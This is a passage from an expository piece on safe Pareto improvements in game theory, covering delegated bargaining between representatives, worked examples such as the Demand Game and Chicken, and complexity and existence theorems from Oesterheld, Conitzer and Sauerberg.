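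An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each country does better armed, whatever its neighbour does. Against an armed neighbour, an unarmed country gets −5 and an armed one gets at least −3. Against an unarmed neighbour, an unarmed country gets at most 2 and an armed one gets 5. DM and RM therefore each strictly dominate DL and RL, and commissions that follow their own judgement will end up in the top left quarter of the table, where war is possible.

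The parliaments can instead tell their commissions to choose only between DL and RL, and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were a war. For instance, each parliament could sign a contract that pays its commission according to this table.

| | Bobbesia: DL | Bobbesia: RL |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: DL** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: RL** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The −3 applies only to the commissions. If both leaders claim the desert, the countries themselves get 1 each, as the first table shows.

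The pretend penalty is essential. If the commissions used the countries' true payoffs for DL and RL, DL would strictly dominate RL (1 against 0, and 2 against 1). Both leaders would then claim the desert and each country would get 1, so a country that would have won the desert under the default would drop from 2 to 1. The contracts also have to be binding, because the same would happen if the commissions expected their parliaments to waive the penalty after a harmless clash.

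### Deriving the improvement

The argument that neither country can lose has three steps.

1. Remove the dominated actions. The commissions would never play DL or RL in the original game, so they would play it just as they would play the smaller game with only DM and RM.
2. Match the two games. The smaller game and the replacement game have the same payoffs for the commissions, with DL in the place of DM and RL in the place of RM. They are isomorphic, meaning that they are the same up to the names of actions and a positive linear rescaling of each player's payoffs. Here no rescaling is needed. The commissions should therefore play DL in the replacement game exactly when they would have played DM in the original.
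3. Compare the matched outcomes, using the countries' own payoffs.

| Default outcome | Payoffs | Outcome of the replacement game | Real payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM, DM | −3, −3 | DL, DL | 1, 1 |
| DM, RM | 2, 0 | DL, RL | 2, 0 |
| RM, DM | 0, 2 | RL, DL | 0, 2 |
| RM, RM | 1, 1 | RL, RL | 1, 1 |

Only the war outcome changes, and it improves by 4 for both countries. If Bobbesia's commission would have yielded to Aliceland's under the default, it still yields and Bobbesia still gets 0. The replacement game is just as hard to bargain over as the original, and it doesn't make the result fairer.

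If the commissions play the symmetric mixed equilibrium, "war" still happens with probability 1/16, but now it is only a quarrel between two leaders. Each country gains 4 × 1/16, so its expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. For any other probability of war, each country gains four times that probability.

### The definition and the correspondence theorem

Let *G* be the original game and *G*\* a replacement in which each representative chooses from some of its original actions, possibly with different payoffs. Let Π(*G*) be the outcome the representatives reach when told to play *G*, and let *u*ᵢ be principal *i*'s payoffs. The principals may be unable to predict Π(*G*), so Oesterheld and Conitzer treat it as a random variable.

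*G*\* is an SPI on *G* if, with certainty, *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*\*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*)) for every principal *i*. It is a strict SPI if at least one principal also has a positive probability of doing strictly better. The replacement for the Demand Game is a strict SPI if war has some chance of happening under the default.

The principals can't check this condition directly if they can't predict either outcome. But they may know something about how the two outcomes are related, which they can express as an outcome correspondence. This is a function Φ that assigns to each outcome *a* of *G* a set Φ(*a*) of outcomes of *G*\*, such that Π(*G*\*) is certain to be in Φ(Π(*G*)). If Φ(*a*) contains a single outcome, the principals know what would happen in *G*\* if *a* would happen in *G*. If Φ(*a*) is empty, *a* never happens. If Φ(*a*) contains every outcome of *G*\*, the correspondence gives no information about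 that case.

Correspondences can be reversed and chained. If Φ relates *G* to *G*′ and Ψ relates *G*′ to *G*\*, then applying Φ and then Ψ relates *G* to *G*\*. In the Demand Game, step 1 assigns the empty set to the 12 outcomes in which some country is unarmed and maps each of the other four to itself. Step 2 replaces DM with DL and RM with RL. Chaining the two steps gives the table of matched outcomes above.

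An outcome correspondence Φ from *G* to *G*\* is Pareto-improving if, for every outcome *a* of *G*, every outcome in Φ(*a*) is at least as good as *a* for every principal. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that *G*\* is an SPI on *G* exactly when there is a Pareto-improving outcome correspondence from *G* to *G*\*.

Suppose first that such a correspondence Φ exists. If the representatives would have reached outcome *a* in *G*, they reach some outcome in Φ(*a*) when they play *G*\*. Every outcome in Φ(*a*) is at least as good as *a* for everyone, so *G*\* is an SPI.

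Now suppose that *G*\* is an SPI. For each outcome *a* of *G*, let Φ(*a*) be the set of all outcomes of *G*\* that are at least as good as *a* for every principal. Φ is Pareto-improving by construction. Because *G*\* is an SPI, Π(*G*\*) is certain to be at least as good as Π(*G*) for every principal, and therefore to be in Φ(Π(*G*)). So Φ is an outcome correspondence.

The first half of the proof is useful because it lets principals establish an SPI without predicting the outcome of either game. The second half doesn't help them find SPIs, because it starts from an SPI and constructs the correspondence from it.

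In their most recent paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld build the three steps into the definition. They first reduce both games by removing dominated actions until none are left. The new game is an "isomorphism SPI" if the reduced games are isomorphic and each outcome in the new game is at least as good for everyone as its match in the old one, with at least one strict improvement. Anyone can check this from the payoff tables alone. But because the definition no longer depends on how the representatives actually play, a game that meets it guarantees an improvement only if the assumptions behind the steps are true.

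They also define a "simple SPI", in which every outcome of the reduced new game is at least as good for everyone as every outcome of the reduced old game. One example is requiring both suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma to stay quiet. By default, the only possible outcome is that both inform, so showing the improvement doesn't require matching one game to another.

Other definitions are broader. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines an SPI as any transformation of the principals' instructions that is guaranteed to leave every principal at least as well off, whatever the original instructions were. For example, the principals could keep their original programs and add a step that replaces an inefficient result with one that is better for all of them. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer extend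 the idea to an outsider who chooses which game other people play and may rank outcomes by a standard other than Pareto improvement.

### Certain gains and expected gains

Judging whether the treaty under which both countries hold back has better expected payoffs than the default requires a forecast of what would happen by default. Aliceland's payoffs show that the SPI is an improvement without any such forecast.

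| What the commissions would do by default | Default | Treaty | SPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither demands it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Symmetric mixed equilibrium, on average | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The SPI is at least as good as the default in every row. The treaty is worse than the default in the second row, but better than the SPI for a country that expects to yield.

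The difference matters most when the parliaments are both optimistic. Suppose each thinks its own commission has a 70 percent chance of winning the desert and the other's has a 20 percent chance, with a 10 percent chance of war. Each then expects 1.1 from the default and refuses the treaty. No other fixed agreement would satisfy both, because they would need at least 2.2 between them and no outcome gives them more than 2. But each expects 1.5 from the SPI. Both parliaments can see that the SPI improves on the default, even though their forecasts can't both be right.

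Parliaments without a forecast can reason in a similar way. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a principal might have several models of how the representatives work, without assigning probabilities to them. One of the few widely accepted principles for choosing in such a situation is to prefer an option that is at least as good under every model and better under some. An SPI meets this standard when compared with the default, but whether a party should prefer it to all its other options depends on the party's beliefs.

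### Dropping dominated actions

All of this rests on two assumptions about the representatives. The elimination assumption is that they never play a strictly dominated action, and that deleting such an action doesn't change what they play. Game theorists rarely question the removal of dominated actions, and a Nash equilibrium never includes an action that repeated removal would delete. But the assumption rules out some imaginable behaviour, such as favouring an action because it dominates many others.

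A more serious problem arises if the representatives can make commitments of their own. Two suspects who can sign a binding agreement may both stay quiet, even though informing strictly dominates staying quiet. Similarly, if the two commissions could negotiate, they might sign their own disarmament treaty and get 1 for each country. With that peaceful default, the replacement game could leave a country worse off, with 0 instead of 1. Repeated play causes a similar problem, because players who expect to meet again can reward each other for choosing a dominated action. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume that the representatives play once, simultaneously, and cannot commit or delegate further. This is a real restriction, since principals who can write binding contracts will often employ representatives who can do so too.

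Removing weakly dominated actions as well leads to a contradiction, because the result can depend on the order of removal. An action is weakly dominated if it is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The following game is an example.

| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Player 1: Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

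Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. If we remove Top first, Right weakly dominates Left, so player 2 must play Right. If we remove Bottom first, Left weakly dominates Right, so player 2 must play Left. An elimination assumption for weak dominance would require player 2 to do both. Strict dominance doesn't have this problem. If action A strictly dominates action B and we remove A first, whatever dominated A also dominates B, so we can still remove B.

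The assumption is also too weak for some games in which an SPI seems obvious. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine giving one country a second way to invade, DM′, with the same payoffs as DM against an armed neighbour but slightly different ones against an unarmed neighbour. Neither version of DM strictly dominates the other, and the two assumptions no longer yield a non-trivial SPI. One could restore the SPI by assuming that the representatives treat duplicate actions as one.

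### Playing isomorphic games alike

The isomorphism assumption is that the representatives play two isomorphic games in matching ways if neither game contains strictly dominated actions. This seems natural for representatives who look only at payoffs, but people also look at labels and history, and Schelling's focal points depend on both.

Suppose Bobbesia lost the last war, so both commissions expect it to back down in any contest between armies. The default outcome then gives Aliceland 2 and Bobbesia 0. The commissions have no such history to go on for a contest between leaders, and if Bobbesia's leader is more stubborn, the replacement game could give Aliceland 0 and Bobbesia 2. The replacement is therefore not safe for Aliceland, even though the payoff tables match.

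Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that relevant context should be part of the description of the game. The assumption would then apply to the two contests only if the principals translated the context along with the actions, for example by instructing both commissions to treat the leaders' contest as if the history of the armies applied to it. This reply defends the assumption by narrowing it, and the principals must still judge which differences their representatives will notice. The experiments by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich are mildly reassuring, since labels had much less influence when the players had different favourites. But the players were strangers choosing between labels, and the history of two neighbouring countries could easily have a stronger effect.

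Another objection is that the assumption excludes representatives who compare payoffs between players, because isomorphic games can differ in the units of each player's payoffs. In the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, where the concerts are worth (4, 1) and (2, 2), two utilitarian representatives would choose Bach for its total of 5. If we triple player 2's payoffs, the concerts are worth (4, 3) and (2, 6), and the representatives choose Stravinsky for its total of 8. They play the two games differently even though the games are isomorphic. This objection matters for SPIs that change the scale of payoffs, but it doesn't affect the Demand Game, where the matched payoffs are identical.

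Some pairs of games can be matched in more than one way. Rock–Paper–Scissors can be matched to itself by leaving every action unchanged, or by replacing Rock with Paper, Paper with Scissors and Scissors with Rock. If the representatives had to respect every match, representatives who play Rock in this game would also have to play Paper in the same game. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this contradiction by assuming only that the representatives respect at least one match. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld express this as a single correspondence that assigns to each outcome all of its possible matches.

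The principals then don't know which match their representatives will follow, but this doesn't affect whether the replacement is an SPI, because if one match is Pareto-improving, they all are. Every match must pair a player's lowest payoff in one game with that player's lowest payoff in the other, and likewise for the highest. These two pairs fix the rescaling, so all matches rescale payoffs in the same way. Suppose one match is Pareto-improving and another pairs outcome *a* with outcome *b*. The first match pairs *b* with some outcome *c* of the original game, and *b* is at least as good as *c* for every principal. Since *a* and *c* both correspond to *b* under the same rescaling, they have the same payoffs, so *b* is also at least as good as *a* for every principal.

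### Why the assumptions are consistent

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that representatives could satisfy both assumptions at once, despite these near-contradictions. They imagine that each representative owns a book. Each page describes a game without strictly dominated actions and recommends one action to the book's owner. The books all describe the same games, and every game without strictly dominated actions is isomorphic to exactly one of them.

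A representative first removes dominated actions from the game it faces, then finds the matching page, translates the names of the actions and plays what the book recommends. If several translations are possible, all representatives use the same fixed rule to choose one. Deleting a dominated action doesn't affect which page they use, so the elimination assumption holds. Isomorphic reduced games lead to the same page, so the isomorphism assumption holds too.

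The books can contain bad advice. For example, both might recommend DM for the Demand Game, which leads to war. The assumptions require each representative to be consistent across games, but they don't require the representatives to coordinate, play an equilibrium or have correct beliefs about each other. The argument shows that such representatives are possible, but not that real commissions or software would behave this way.

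The books also allow for random choices. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, a fixed recommendation seems foolish if the opponent might guess it. Oesterheld and Conitzer suppose that the publisher chose the recommendation at random before printing, so the representative does the same thing in any two matching games. A commission that randomized separately in each game would satisfy only a weaker condition. The probabilities in the two games would match, but Aliceland might get 0 in the replacement game when it would have gotten 2 under the default. Its expected payoff would still rise by four times the probability of war. Since the representatives play only one of the two games, nobody could tell the two kinds of randomization apart.

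### Conditional instructions

So far we have assumed that the two parliaments adopt the new instructions together. If Aliceland told its commission to stay unarmed whatever Bobbesia did, Bobbesia could tell its own commission to raise an army, and Aliceland would get −5 and Bobbesia 5. Each parliament therefore needs to make its instruction depend on the other's.

A program game models such instructions. Each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. Oesterheld and Conitzer also let a program tell an intelligent representative to play a given game as well as it can, so the principal needn't know how to play it. In the Demand Game, both parliaments could submit a program that has the representative play the replacement game if the other program is identical, and plays DM otherwise.

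A parliament that submitted a different program would face an invading army, and its best reply would be RM, for a payoff of 0. No outcome of the replacement game gives either country less than 0, so neither parliament can gain by switching. The two programs are therefore a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

Comparing the programs' text avoids the risk that they run forever, which could happen if each had to run the other to see whether it would cooperate. However, two programs with the same purpose but slightly different wording would each act as if the other were uncooperative. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that more elaborate schemes could replace the comparison, such as having the programs simulate each other. The principals could also sign a joint contract that takes effect only once everyone has signed.

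The general theorem relies on the minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff that the other players can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the Demand Game it is 0 for each country. The theorem is that for every SPI there is a program equilibrium in which the representatives play it, provided that the default gives each player at least its minimax payoff on average. To prove it, let every player submit a program that plays the SPI if all the programs are identical and otherwise holds the deviating player down to its minimax payoff. Then for each player,

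payoff from deviating ≤ minimax payoff ≤ expected payoff of the default ≤ expected payoff of the SPI

so no one gains by deviating.

The condition about the default can fail in the kind of bargaining that SPIs are meant for. In the capped split, where each party can insist or give way, party 1 can always secure 50 and party 2 can always secure 33.3. If both representatives are certain to insist, the default gives each party 0. A change that raised this to 10 each would be an SPI, but not a stable one, because party 1 could get 50 by instructing its representative to give way. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. Even if both commissions in the Demand Game were certain to invade, the SPI would give each country 1, which is more than it could get by deviating.

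Program equilibrium is also a weak condition. Oesterheld and Conitzer quote a theorem by Tennenholtz (2004) that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could reach with independent strategies, as long as each player gets at least its minimax payoff. Two programs that carry out the treaty can therefore be in equilibrium, but so can two programs that give Aliceland 2 and Bobbesia 0. The theorem shows that an SPI can be stable once both sides have adopted it, but the reason to adopt it has to come from its safety.

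A principal can make a conditional commitment by changing its representative's payoffs, as in earlier work by Amartya Sen (1974) and Werner Raub (1990). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each principal can tell its representative to prefer staying quiet if the other stays quiet, and informing if the other informs. If both do, mutual silence becomes an equilibrium, and both representatives prefer it to mutual informing. Raub's approach needs no contract that refers to the other side's instructions. But Raub assumes that the principals know how the original game would go, whereas SPIs are meant for principals who don't.

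### Unilateral safe Pareto improvements

Sometimes only one player can make binding commitments. A unilateral SPI changes the actions and payoffs of one representative and leaves the others with their original instructions. Neither country can achieve the Demand Game's SPI this way, because a country that disarmed alone would give the other a reason to invade.

The Complicated Temptation Game does have a unilateral SPI. Two players each send a robot to work on Project 1 or Project 2. The robots work better on the same project, but player 1 prefers both to work on Project 2 and player 2 prefers Project 1. They also share a resource, which Robot 2 manages. Robot 1 can try to steal from it (T) or refrain (R), and Robot 2 can control access tightly (C) or leave it free (F). The number in each action shows the project. These are the payoffs in the 2021 version of the paper.

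| | Player 2: C1 | Player 2: C2 | Player 2: F1 | Player 2: F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: T1** | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Player 1: T2** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Player 1: R1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 5 | 3, 2 |
| **Player 1: R2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |

Stealing strictly dominates refraining for player 1. Once the R rows are eliminated, tight control strictly dominates free access for player 2. The robots are left with the top left quarter of the table, where they waste effort on theft and control and still have to settle on a project.

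Player 1 can improve on this by restricting Robot 1 to R1 and R2. If Robot 1 can't steal, free access strictly dominates tight control, so Robot 2 will choose between F1 and F2 without new instructions. Player 1 also tells Robot 1 to give the four remaining outcomes the same values it would have given the matching outcomes with theft and control, which are 2, 1, 1 and 4. Player 2's payoffs are each 1 higher than in the matching outcomes, so the new game is isomorphic to the old one.

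| Default outcome | Payoffs | Outcome of the new game | Real payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, C1 | 2, 4 | R1, F1 | 3, 5 |
| T1, C2 | 1, 1 | R1, F2 | 3, 2 |
| T2, C1 | 1, 1 | R2, F1 | 2, 2 |
| T2, C2 | 4, 2 | R2, F2 | 5, 3 |

Both players gain in every case. If player 1 forbade theft without also using the artificial payoffs, the robots might choose a different project. In the original game, Robot 1 does better on Project 1 only if it thinks there is more than a 75 percent chance that Robot 2 will choose it too. With player 1's true payoffs for refraining from theft, that threshold drops to about 67 percent. The robots might then choose Project 1 when they would otherwise have chosen Project 2, and player 1 would get 3 instead of 4.

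One could object that if only player 1 can commit, it has no reason to consider player 2's payoff. Player 1 could order Robot 1 to play R2. Robot 2's best reply is F2, so player 1 would get 5, the most it can get from any unilateral SPI of this kind.

Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that player 2 may not simply accept this. If the robots would otherwise have settled on Project 1, the order to play R2 reduces player 2's payoff from 4 to 3, and player 2 may retaliate even if that lowers its own payoff further. They compare this with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Standard theory predicts that the second person will accept almost any offer, but in experiments people often split the money equally. A sense of fairness can work like a commitment to punish anyone who exploits the first move, and a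 player who can't sign contracts may still want a reputation for resisting coercion. Player 2 has no such grievance against a unilateral SPI, since it never leaves player 2 worse off than the default, and Oesterheld and Conitzer expect a reputation for going along with such changes to usually be an advantage.

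## Which games allow safe Pareto improvements

The Demand Game has an SPI because every military action has an unarmed counterpart. If the two countries could choose only between DM and RM, new instructions to the commissions would not help, because any rearrangement of the four outcomes that improved on war would make another outcome worse. A different kind of commitment could still work, so whether a game allows an SPI depends on what the parties can commit to as well as on the payoffs.

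### Searching for a better copy of the game

When the principals can restrict their representatives' actions and change their payoffs, as in the Demand Game, they can look for an SPI by first removing the dominated actions. The outcomes that remain are the possible default outcomes. The principals then look for a better copy of the remaining game among the original actions. Each remaining action needs its own counterpart, and each combination of counterparts must be at least as good for every principal as the combination it replaces. The representatives' original payoffs for the new outcomes don't matter, because the principals can replace them with the payoffs from the old outcomes.

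Finding a suitable copy can be hard, even though checking a proposed one cell by cell is easy. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether a game has an SPI of this kind is NP-complete, even with two players. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for solving any NP-complete problem, and a method for one would give a method for all of them.

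The proof starts from the subgraph isomorphism problem, which is to decide whether we can assign each point of a small network to a different point of a large one so that every link in the small network maps to a link in the large one. Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this problem into a game with one block of outcomes for each network. In each block, both players have an action for every point of that network. When player 1 picks point *i* and player 2 picks a different point *j*, player 1 gets 1 if a link runs from *i* to *j* and 0 if not.

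Dominance keeps default play within the small network's block. An SPI must move play to the large network's block without lowering anyone's payoff, so it cannot map a linked pair, worth 1, to an unlinked pair, worth 0. Both players must use the same assignment because payoffs are higher when they pick the same point, and extra actions rule out other ways of moving play. The game then has an SPI exactly when the small network fits into the large one, so a fast method for finding SPIs would also quickly solve subgraph isomorphism, which is NP-complete.

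This result is about the worst case. If the players have *m* actions between them and *l* remain after removing the dominated ones, a computer can try every possible copy in roughly *m* to the power *l* steps. That is manageable when *l* is small, as in the Demand Game, where *l* is 4. In a negotiation over a long contract, every combination of clauses could be a separate action, so the search could take too long.

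### Where the difficulty comes from

In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer treat each game as a variable whose value is the outcome the players would reach. An assumption about how the outcomes of two games correspond is a constraint on those two variables, and the variables and constraints together form a binary constraint structure. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is at least as good as the other's in every assignment that satisfies all the constraints.

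If the constraints can be of any kind, deciding whether one game on a finite list is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. This means that a counterexample (one assignment in which the new game turns out worse) is easy to check, but showing that none exists can be very hard.

New correspondences can be derived with simple rules, such as chaining two correspondences, reversing one, or combining two that link the same pair of games. These rules are fast but can miss safe improvements. Suppose games A, B, C and D each have three possible outcomes, numbered 1 to 3. We assume that C and D end in different numbers, and that A and B each end in a number different from both of those. Then A and B must both end in the one remaining number. Chaining doesn't reveal this, because knowing only that A differs from C and that C differs from B leaves every combination of A and B possible. If each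 outcome of B is slightly better than the outcome of A with the same number, B is a safe improvement that the rules fail to find.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the rules find every safe improvement if the constraints are "max-closed", meaning that we can rank the outcomes of each game so that whenever a constraint allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows the pair of the higher-ranked outcomes from each game. The ranking need not reflect anyone's preferences. The elimination and isomorphism assumptions meet this condition, as does the assumption that players reach a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium whenever the game has one.

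Comparing the games in a list takes only polynomial time once their correspondences are written out. Searching for an SPI is hard because the principals can create so many different games by changing actions and payoffs. The completeness result also extends to infinite collections of games, so the earlier NP-completeness theorem covers every SPI that the two assumptions imply, not only those the simple rules can derive.

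### Replacing one outcome at a time

The principals can avoid searching for a complete copy if they can use a token game, in which the players make symbolic moves after committing to translate the result into real actions. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, the principals decide in advance which real outcome, or lottery over real outcomes, each token result stands for. They can still give their representatives artificial payoffs.

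Suppose again that Aliceland and Bobbesia have only DM and RM. They can have their commissions play a token version of the game with the usual payoffs, including −3 each if both choose the token for DM. If both do choose it, the countries actually play RM and get 1 each. After any of the other three token results, the countries play the actions that the chosen tokens represent.

The principals can replace one outcome and leave the rest alone, so a strict SPI exists exactly when at least one possible default outcome is inefficient compared with all lotteries over the original outcomes. A computer can check each outcome in polynomial time by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum under linear constraints. The principals need to know which outcomes are possible by default, but not how likely they are.

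The token game must not change how much the players value the real outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that in Chicken, a driver's reward may be the admiration of friends for taking a serious risk. A token game that removes the risk may also remove the admiration.

Even with commitments this strong, requiring safety can rule out agreements that would raise both principals' expected payoffs. In another of their examples, the possible default outcomes resemble Chicken. A clash gives both players −5, a win for one side gives 4 to the winner and 0 to the loser, and mutual restraint gives 1 each. A pair of dominated actions would give 3 each. Suppose the representatives would reach each of the two winning outcomes half the time. Each principal then gets 2 on average, and a treaty to use the dominated actions would raise this to 3. No SPI can achieve this improvement, because (4, 0) and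 (0, 4) are both efficient and an SPI must leave efficient outcomes unchanged.

### Promises that others can check

Artificial payoffs require a lot of trust. Bobbesia has to believe that Aliceland's commission really dislikes a quarrel between leaders as much as a war, and it could verify this only by examining the commission's reasoning. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that this seems impossible when the parties make their own decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, they study commitments that are verifiable ex post, meaning that others can tell whether a player kept its promise by observing the game. Courts or the threat of a bad reputation can enforce such promises, and the players no longer need representatives.

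The simplest promise of this kind is disarmament, a commitment not to take certain actions. In one example, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract, and each can make a low, medium or high demand. Alice is a lawyer and can hide loopholes in the fine print, which benefits her whatever Bob does. Bob therefore insists on a simple contract, which limits the damage but is less useful to both. If Alice publicly promises not to use loopholes, Bob can accept a complicated contract. They still have to bargain over their demands, but every outcome is now worth exactly 1 more to each of them. Two medium demands, for instance, give 5 each instead of 4. (With the published payoffs, Bob is indifferent between the two kinds of contract once the loopholes are gone, so the argument needs simple contracts to cost him at least a little.)

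Disarmament leaves the players' real payoffs in place, so the smaller game has to resemble the original without the use of artificial payoffs. Disarmament fails in the Demand Game, where two unarmed countries with their true payoffs would both claim the desert. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that deciding whether a game has a disarmament SPI is NP-complete. Even checking a given disarmament is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. Researchers commonly believe that this problem is harder than polynomial-time problems but easier than NP-complete ones.

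Token games become verifiable if the players use their real payoffs. In the Seaway Dispute, melting ice has opened a passage between two countries. Each country can claim either the disputed part or the full seaway, with its navy or by announcement. Claiming the full seaway is dominated, because a country that does so alone provokes international outrage. By default, both countries therefore claim the disputed part and face a game like Chicken.

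| | Country 2: announcement | Country 2: navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: announcement** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Country 1: navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If both countries claimed the full seaway, one by navy and the other by announcement, they would get 8 and −1, for a total of 7. If each country expects 5, no fixed agreement can satisfy both. But they can each write "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, reveal their choices together, and carry out a lottery that depends on what they wrote.

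| | Country 2 writes "announcement" | Country 2 writes "navy" |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 writes "announcement"** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| **Country 1 writes "navy"** | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

For example, the lottery behind (5, 2) gives (8, −1) with probability 2/3 and (−1, 8) with probability 1/3. Every payoff *v* in the first table becomes 0.6*v* + 2 in the second, which is 40 percent of the way from *v* to 5. The two games are therefore isomorphic.

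### Why efficient outcomes block improvement

With real payoffs, the players can't change one outcome alone, because keeping the games isomorphic requires them to apply the same linear formula, *mv* + *b* with *m* > 0, to every payoff *v* of a given player. This limits them severely whenever a possible default outcome is already efficient.

Nobody's payoff in an efficient outcome can rise without someone else's falling, so an SPI must leave every payoff in that outcome unchanged. If a linear formula leaves two different payoffs of a player unchanged, it leaves all of that player's payoffs unchanged. One unchanged payoff is enough to prevent a player from gaining if it lies between two of their other payoffs, because payoffs below it fall if the slope *m* is above 1, and payoffs above it fall if *m* is below 1.

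Sauerberg and Oesterheld fully characterize which two-player games allow SPIs. A token game with real payoffs can be an SPI if none of the possible default outcomes is efficient, as in the Seaway Dispute. If two or more different payoff pairs are efficient, no SPI exists. If exactly one pair is efficient, the existence of an SPI depends on whether that pair gives the players their highest, lowest or intermediate payoffs. For any number of players, linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether an SPI exists.

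In the capped split, where each party can insist on its own rule or give way, both (66.7, 33.3) and (50, 50) are efficient. No token game with real payoffs can be an SPI there, although both parties would like to replace the outcome in which they get nothing. Chicken without the Concede option has the same problem. With artificial payoffs, the principals could replace the bad outcome in either game, so they give up a considerable benefit if they require verifiability.

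*Promises Made, Promises Kept* also considers players who can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, for example because they had planned to copy a public figure or follow the advice in a forthcoming paper. If every player can do this, they can agree to replace any inefficient default outcome with a better one. An SPI therefore exists whenever a possible default outcome is inefficient, and finding one takes polynomial time. If only one player can do it, deciding whether an SPI exists is NP-hard. In practice, it is difficult to make the revelation credible because players have an incentive to misreport their defaults. In Chicken, for example, if an agreement makes collisions harmless, each driver has a reason to claim that they had planned to dare.

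### Burning money

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the players of a token game additional powers. The first is money burning, a commitment to destroy part of one's own payoff. Money burning can help keep a token game isomorphic to the original, even though it seems useless for making anyone better off.

In the example, one possible default outcome is efficient and gives (6, 2), which is player 1's best result but an intermediate one for player 2. Player 2's payoffs therefore have to stay the same, while player 1's other payoffs can rise towards 6. The token game moves each of these other payoffs halfway to 6, so the default payoffs (4, 0) have to become (5, 0). No lottery gives player 1 more than 4 while keeping player 2 at 0. However, a pair of dominated actions gives each player 5, so the players commit to those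 actions and player 2 burns its 5, which results in (5, 0).

A two-player game allows an SPI with money burning in two cases. In one, no possible default outcome is efficient. In the other, exactly one possible default payoff pair is efficient, and it gives at least one player the highest of two or more possible default payoffs.

These extra SPIs are rather unattractive. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if a two-player game has no SPI with ordinary token games, money burning cannot create one from which both players gain. In the example, player 2 has to destroy 5 units and ends up with the same payoff as by default.

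### Payments between the players

Payments are much more powerful. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer payoff to each other without loss or budget limits. A token result is then feasible if its total payoff is no lower than the lowest total in the original game and no higher than the highest.

In Chicken, player 2 never chooses Concede by default, but conceding gives the players a total of 8, while no default outcome gives them more than 6. The players can therefore change every default payoff *v* to 0.5*v* + 2.5. For example, the payoffs (5, 1) become (5, 3). To achieve this, player 1 dares, player 2 concedes, and player 1 pays player 2 three of the resulting 8 units.

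The existence theorem for payments resembles the earlier ones, with the highest total payoff in place of efficiency. An SPI exists if no possible default outcome reaches the highest total in the game. If some do, an SPI exists only if some player gets the same payoff in all of them, this payoff is the player's highest or lowest, and the player also has another possible payoff. The theorem holds for any number of players, and linear programming can find the SPIs.

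Payments can help even in games without dominated actions, as in this asymmetric version of Chicken.

| | Player 2: Dare | Player 2: Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Dare** | −9, −9 | 6, 1 |
| **Player 1: Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Only (Dare, Swerve) reaches the highest total, 7, so its payoffs must stay at 6 and 1. Player 2's payoff of 1 lies between −9 and 5, so none of player 2's payoffs can change. Player 1's highest payoff is 6, so player 1's other payoffs can move towards 6. The tightest limit comes from (Swerve, Dare), where player 2 gets 5. This leaves at most 2 for player 1, which is a fifth of the way from 1 to 6. Moving each of player 1's payoffs a fifth of the way to 6 gives the formula 0.8*v* + 1.2 and the following token game.

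| | Player 2: token Dare | Player 2: token Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: token Dare** | −6, −9 | 6, 1 |
| **Player 1: token Swerve** | 2, 5 | 3.6, 3 |

If the token result is (Swerve, Dare), for instance, the players actually play (Dare, Swerve) and player 1 pays player 2 four units, which leaves player 1 with 2 and player 2 with 5. No other SPI of this kind gives either player more in any outcome.

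This SPI rescales only one player's payoffs, so it may not be safe if the players compare payoffs with each other. Players who wanted to maximise the total payoff would choose (Dare, Swerve) in the original game, but (Dare, Swerve) and (Swerve, Dare) have the same total in the token game, so player 1 could end up with 2 instead of 6.

### Selling the surplus to an outsider

The asymmetric example is also wasteful. If both players choose token Dare, their payoffs have to add up to −15, although they could add up to 7. One way to bring the total down to −15 is to stage a real collision with 88 percent probability. The players can't keep the difference, because the token game would then no longer be isomorphic to the original.

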